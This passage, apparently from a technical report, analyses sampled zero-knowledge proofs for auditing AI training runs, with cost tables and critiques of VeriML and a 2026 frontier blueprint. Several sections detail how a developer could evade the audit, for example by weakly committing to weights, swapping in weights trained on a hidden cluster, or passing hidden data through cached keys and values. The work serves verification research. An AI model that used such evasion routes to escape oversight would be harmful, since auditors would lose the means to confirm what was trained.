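A sampled proof covers only parts of the run that the auditor picks at random. It doesn't reveal the weights to the auditor, as recomputation does, or require trust in a chip manufacturer, as attested chips do. It takes far less computation than a full proof, but gives the auditor only some chance of catching a false run.

### What a fixed budget buys

If proving takes r times as much compute as training, and the developer uses a share b of its training compute for proofs, it can prove a fraction b/r of the run. If r is 1,000 and b is 1%, that is one step in 100,000. Llama 3.1 405B took about a million steps, so its developer could prove about ten.

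If a fraction f of the steps is false, k random checks miss all the false ones with probability (1 − f)^k. When 1% of the steps are false, ten checks miss them 90% of the time. The table applies a 1% budget to the overheads estimated earlier for large models.

| Overhead multiple | Steps proved out of a million | Chance of catching a run with 1% false steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 125 | 72% |
| 400 | 25 | 22% |
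| 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 2,400 | 4 | 4% |
| 15,000 | less than 1 | under 1% |

To have a 99% chance of catching the developer, the auditor needs to check 44 steps if 10% of the steps are false, 459 if 1% are, and about 4,600 if 0.1% are. These numbers barely depend on the length of the run, so sampling saves the most on long runs.

The auditor can get more checks from the same budget by sampling single texts instead of whole steps. This helps catch widespread cheating, but not cheating confined to a tiny part of the run. Each step of Llama's run processed about 7,800 texts of 2,048 tokens, so a budget for ten steps also covers about 78,000 single texts from all over the run. If the developer falsified one text in 10,000, the auditor would miss the cheating only 0.04% of the time. But if the developer falsified a single text in each of 1% of the steps, the auditor would catch it about 10% of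 the time, about as often as if it had checked ten whole steps.

Checking part of a step also requires the developer to commit to that part's input and output values before knowing which parts the auditor will pick. Otherwise, the developer could compute only those parts honestly.

### Early sampled proofs: VeriML and zkMLaaS

*VeriML* proposed a sampled proof in 2019 for customers who pay a cloud service to train a model. The proof is meant to catch a service that, for example, claims 10,000 steps but runs only 1,000. The service sends the customer a short identifier that commits it to the weights after each step, and the customer then picks steps at random. For each one, the service returns to the nearest saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step, and proves that the step leads from one committed identifier to the next. The customer receives the model only after paying.

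If the service skipped 30% of the steps, 10 random checks would have a 97% chance of catching it, and 14 would have a more than 99% chance. *VeriML* assumes that the service cheats only to save money, which would require skipping a lot of work, so a few checks are enough.

The largest network tested had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Proving one training step on 128 images took 16.7 seconds. The step itself takes about 9 × 10⁷ FLOP, or roughly a millisecond on one processor core with ordinary training software, so proving it took roughly 18,000 times as long. The ratio is only about 11 if the proving time is compared with the reported 1.5 seconds without a proof, because that is the time to run the proof's own circuit, which is much slower than ordinary training software. Checking each proof took the customer's laptop 1.2 seconds, far longer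 than a customer who had the data would have needed to repeat the step.

The identifiers also look too weak to serve as commitments. To avoid hashing all the weights inside the proof, the service multiplies each weight by a random coefficient, adds up the results and hashes only the total. Many sets of weights have the same total. With coefficients 3 and 5, for example, the weights (4, 1) and (−1, 4) both give 17. The service knows the coefficients while it trains, because it needs them to compute the identifiers. It could therefore commit to invented totals and wait until the customer challenges a step to look for weights that fit them. The security analysis in *VeriML* treats the coefficients as if they were random from the service's point of view. A Merkle root of all the weights would prevent this, but it takes more hashing.

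Balan and colleagues describe a similar system called zkMLaaS, in which the customer challenges random steps from random passes over the data. Its models lose 1–4% in accuracy because the prover rounds numbers and replaces some functions with simpler ones.

### A blueprint for frontier pretraining

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues design a way to prove randomly sampled training steps for models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and estimate its cost. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The proof would check the GPUs' exact floating-point operations, so the auditor would not have to accept small numerical differences that a cheating developer could exploit.

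The protocol works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash that commits it to a description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks a batch from the dataset, and the developer runs and proves one training step on it. This ties the description to a real computation.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays in every layer: the layer's input and output, the output of attention, and the queries, keys and values that attention uses to compare tokens. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, where each entry includes a hash of the one before.
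4. Devices on the network cables hash the data that servers send each other.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the chain and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
6. The developer reloads the weights for those steps, repeats the computation on its own GPUs, and proves that the chosen entries are correct.

The network devices are needed because the developer makes all the other commitments itself. Without an independent record, it could commit to a consistent set of numbers for a computation that never took place on the declared machines. Ideally, the auditor would own the devices. Until such devices are available, network cards that sign their own records could be used instead, but the auditor would have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

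Neither type of device captures traffic between GPUs in the same server. Matching the observed traffic to the developer's arrays is also unsolved, because Nvidia's communication software has no fixed public format for the data it sends. The layout of the data depends on settings, and some messages contain partial sums.

A zkVM produces the proof by running a public checking program. The program receives the relevant numbers from the developer, uses Merkle paths to confirm that they match the commitments, and checks the arithmetic that connects them, without repeating the training.

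### 4,605 entries per matrix product

In one of the attention matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 405B, each output entry is a sum of 16,384 products. To check an entry, the program repeats the multiplications and additions in the GPU's order and rounds as the GPU does. Each multiplication with its addition takes 90 constraints, so an entry takes about 1.5 million constraints, or 1.5 seconds on one GPU at the assumed speed of a million constraints per second.

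For 2,048 tokens, the product has 33.5 million entries, and checking all of them would take the year and a half calculated earlier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check 4,605 random entries instead, which takes less than two hours. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is below 10⁻²⁰. Detecting errors in 0.1% of the entries with the same confidence takes ten times as many samples.

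Training also uses each weight matrix in two products during the backward pass. Checking 4,605 entries of every product in all 126 layers, plus a smaller sample of the attention outputs, takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. This would take a cluster of 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000.

The auditor would therefore make many small challenges and only a few of this size. The paper suggests the following mix.

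| Challenge | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is 0.33% of the $100 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for the training run. Most of the overhead comes during training, where making the GPUs' results reproducible adds 1.6–8.2% and hashing adds an estimated 0.5–1.5%. Altogether, verification would add about 2–10% to the cost of training.

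The paper contrasts its overhead with the 500,000-fold estimate by Baker and colleagues, which was for proving an entire computation. Most of the difference arises because the paper's method proves only a tiny part of the computation. A full-step challenge takes 7,200 GPU-hours and covers 2,048 tokens, which an H100 would process in about 12 seconds of training. Even with sampling inside each matrix product, the challenge uses about two million times as much GPU time as the computation it checks.

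### Does the estimate hold up?

Nobody has measured the speed of a million constraints per second for this kind of proof, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say it may be optimistic. They put the number of constraints per multiplication and addition between 50 and 150. With a prover ten times slower and 150 constraints, the challenge mix would cost $5.4 million.

The size of a training step makes a bigger difference. The estimate assumes 2,048 tokens per step, but Meta used up to 16 million. Most of the computation doesn't depend on the batch size, because checking 4,605 random entries gives the same assurance for a matrix of any size. The exception is the gradient of the weights, where every entry is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. To check one such entry in a full-sized step, the program would have to repeat 16 million multiplications instead of 2,048.

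A full-step challenge would then require about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ constraints, 220 times the estimate, and cost $3.3 million. The ten full-step challenges in the suggested mix would cost $33 million, a third of the training budget.

The auditor can reduce the cost of checking large batches by challenging only part of a step. Suppose the GPUs work in 128 groups, each processing 125,000 tokens and adding up its own gradient before the groups combine their results. If the developer commits to each group's gradient, the auditor can challenge one group at a time, for about $40,000 per challenge. The auditor must also check that the groups' gradients add up to the total, which takes little extra work. But if only one group's gradient is false, challenging a random group in that step has only a 1 in 128 chance of finding it.

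Checking an entry also requires a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other. The estimate includes six Merkle paths per entry, or about 9,000 constraints. If the row and the column are each a single item in their trees, the proof still has to hash them, which takes about 300,000 constraints at eight numbers per hash call. That is a fifth as many as the arithmetic takes. If every number is a separate item with its own path, the proof needs 49 million constraints, 33 times as many as the arithmetic. The backward pass uses some of the same matrices with rows and columns swapped, so the developer would probably need two trees for each of them.

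The program checks attention much less reliably than it checks the other operations. GPUs compute attention without storing the intermediate scores, so to check a single output, the program has to recompute a token's comparisons with all the others. To limit this computation, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check only 500 outputs per layer. If 1% of a layer's attention outputs are wrong, the program misses the errors 0.7% of the time, compared with less than once in 10²⁰ for the other products.

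The paper overstates the number of constraints needed to check everything in a 2,048-token step by a factor of 25. It gives 5.5 × 10¹⁸, but training takes three multiply-adds per weight for each token, so the total should be about 90 × 3 × 405 × 10⁹ × 2,048, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷. Sampling therefore saves a factor of about 8,600, not the 82,000 that the paper reports. The error doesn't affect the cost of the sampled proof, which comes from a separate count.

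The estimate for hashing during training looks reasonable for full-sized batches. With 16 million tokens spread over 16,384 GPUs, each GPU would hash about 17 GB per step. At the assumed 80–120 GB per second, that takes about 0.2 seconds of a six-second step, and the GPU can train at the same time. But the estimate leaves out the gradients, which the developer also has to commit to if the auditor wants to check the backward pass.

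### Replaying an old step

To answer a challenge, the developer needs the weights from just before the chosen step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose storing the weights of the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 TB at 16 bits per weight. Proving the weight update also requires the optimiser state, which brings the total to about 490 TB.

At Meta's pace, 100 steps take ten minutes. The auditor would have to choose its challenges within that time, so that the developer could save the weights for the challenged steps before deleting the rest. The paper describes such a variant, with a separate random seed for each stretch of training. The auditor has to reveal each seed after the developer commits to that stretch but before it deletes the weights.

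To answer challenges after training ends, the developer could save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and repeat the training from there, but hardware faults make this risky. The paper cites rates of one silent error (a chip returning a wrong number without warning) per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A stretch of 1,000 steps takes 27,000 GPU-hours, so it would contain between 0.3 and 3 such errors on average. A repeat would not reproduce them, and every later value would probably differ from the commitments. The protocol treats a failed repeat as a failed audit, so an honest developer could often fail. If the auditor tolerated such failures, dishonest developers could blame their own on hardware faults.

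### What nobody has built yet

No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's backward pass in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA prove backward passes, but in number formats chosen for the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the floating-point proof the riskiest of their thirteen open problems. Their first target is to prove the gradients of a million-parameter model, matching the GPU's results exactly. They say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

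Someone would also have to work out how each type of GPU groups additions and rounds the results, then write matching constraints by hand. If the constraints were slightly wrong, the program would reject honest training.

The blueprint covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many frontier models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. For these models, the developer would also have to commit to the choice of experts for each token and prove that they were the highest-scoring ones. These choices affect which data the servers send each other, which makes the traffic even harder to match to the commitments.

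The blueprint doesn't cover reinforcement learning either. Because the model generates its own training data, the developer would have to commit to the random seeds for generating text and prove that the model produced the answers it later trained on. If another model scored the answers, the developer would have to prove that model's training too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

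### Sampling with a fixed-point prover

The blueprint's challenges are expensive because they require proving floating-point arithmetic exactly. The table compares the cost of proving Llama 3.1 405B's training computation for one 2,048-token text, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Method | What it checks | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint's full-step challenge | 4,605 entries of most matrix products, in exact floating point | $14,000 |
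| Overhead of 15,000 (VeriLoRA, if its timings cover one layer) | Everything, in fixed point | about $100 |
| Overhead of 400 (VeriLoRA, if its timings cover the whole model) | Everything, in fixed point | about $3 |
| Overhead of 80 (FlashProve, if it worked as well for training) | Everything, in fixed point | about $0.55 |

With the compute needed for the blueprint's challenge mix, a developer could prove about 120,000 texts in full at an overhead of 400. Llama's run processed that many texts in 15 steps, but the auditor could draw the sample from anywhere in the run. The developer would also have to prove that the gradients of the sampled texts went into the weight updates.

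But these proofs describe the run exactly only if the developer trains in the prover's number format. Otherwise the auditor has to allow a tolerance, which a dishonest developer can exploit, as with VFT. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit sums would remove the rounding that breaks Freivalds' test. Some GPUs already support this arithmetic, but the researchers know of no frontier model that used it throughout pretraining.

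### When a millionfold overhead is tolerable

For some claims, sampling may work even with a very slow prover. Suppose rival states agree that a data center may run finished models but not train new ones. Network devices record everything its servers send, and the operator has to show that the recorded text came from an approved model. If the operator uses 0.1% of its compute for proofs, and proving a token takes a million times as much compute as generating it, the operator can prove one token in a billion.

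An operator who replaced some of the model's output with hidden data could expect to send about a billion false tokens before the auditor checked one of them. At a few bytes per token, that is a few gigabytes. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes 810 GB, so the operator could hardly use this channel to coordinate the training of a large model across servers.

The main objection is that a proof of one new token must also cover the text before it. With 10,000 earlier tokens, that takes up to 10,000 times as much work, in which case the same budget is enough to prove only one token in ten trillion.

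The operator could avoid this by committing to the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens. The proof then covers only the newest token and takes the stored numbers as given. However, each step then outputs the new keys and values as well as the token. For Llama 3.1 405B, the keys and values take up about 500 KB per token. If the operator can send them to other servers, a billion false steps could carry 500 TB of hidden data instead of a few gigabytes. Limiting traffic between servers would reduce this amount.

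*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design of this kind. Its first choice is to rerun the samples on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" in case the technology matures. Both versions pick random samples from records the operator has already committed to.

A billion false tokens may do little harm in this setting, but in training, even a single false step can matter.

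### A few altered steps

If 1% of the steps in a run are false, checking 1,000 random steps has a 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ probability of missing them all. If one step in a million is false, the same 1,000 checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their protocol as a way to detect widespread cheating.

Even this assurance would cost more than their headline overhead of 2–10%, which is based on a suggested mix with only ten full-step challenges. Checking 1,000 steps in full would cost $14 million by their estimate, raising the total overhead to about 16–24%.

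Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their approach to the PCP theorem. Under that theorem, a verifier can check a proof by reading only a few random places in it, if the prover writes it in a redundant form, which spreads any error across the whole text. A record of a training run has no such redundancy. After one false step, the developer can continue honestly from the altered weights, and every other step will pass its check.

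A single false step can replace all the weights with another model's. A developer could train a model on a hidden cluster with ten times the declared compute, swap it in during the declared run and continue from there. The paper argues that checking a limit on compute needs only $15,000–25,000 worth of challenges, because a larger model, extra data or additional steps would all leave clear traces. But its list of ways to cheat doesn't include swapping in weights trained on a hidden cluster.

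An extra check could make such a swap much harder. Normal training moves each weight only a tiny distance per step, roughly limited by the learning rate, while a swap moves nearly all of them much further. The auditor could therefore pick ten random weights after every step and have the developer prove that none had moved too far. With about 2,000 constraints per Merkle path, this would take around 40,000 constraints per step, or about 11 GPU-hours for a million steps. To get around the check, the developer would have to move the weights gradually over many false steps, which random challenges are likely to find.

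This doesn't help when the false steps look like ordinary training. At 16 million tokens per step, the 150 million undeclared tokens that could teach a model benchmark answers fit into about ten steps, and the weights would move no further than usual in those steps. Checking 1,000 random steps out of a million would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the ten. To have a 99% chance, the auditor would have to check 37% of all steps, which would take about 30 times as much compute as the training run, even if proving a step took only 80 times as much compute as running it.
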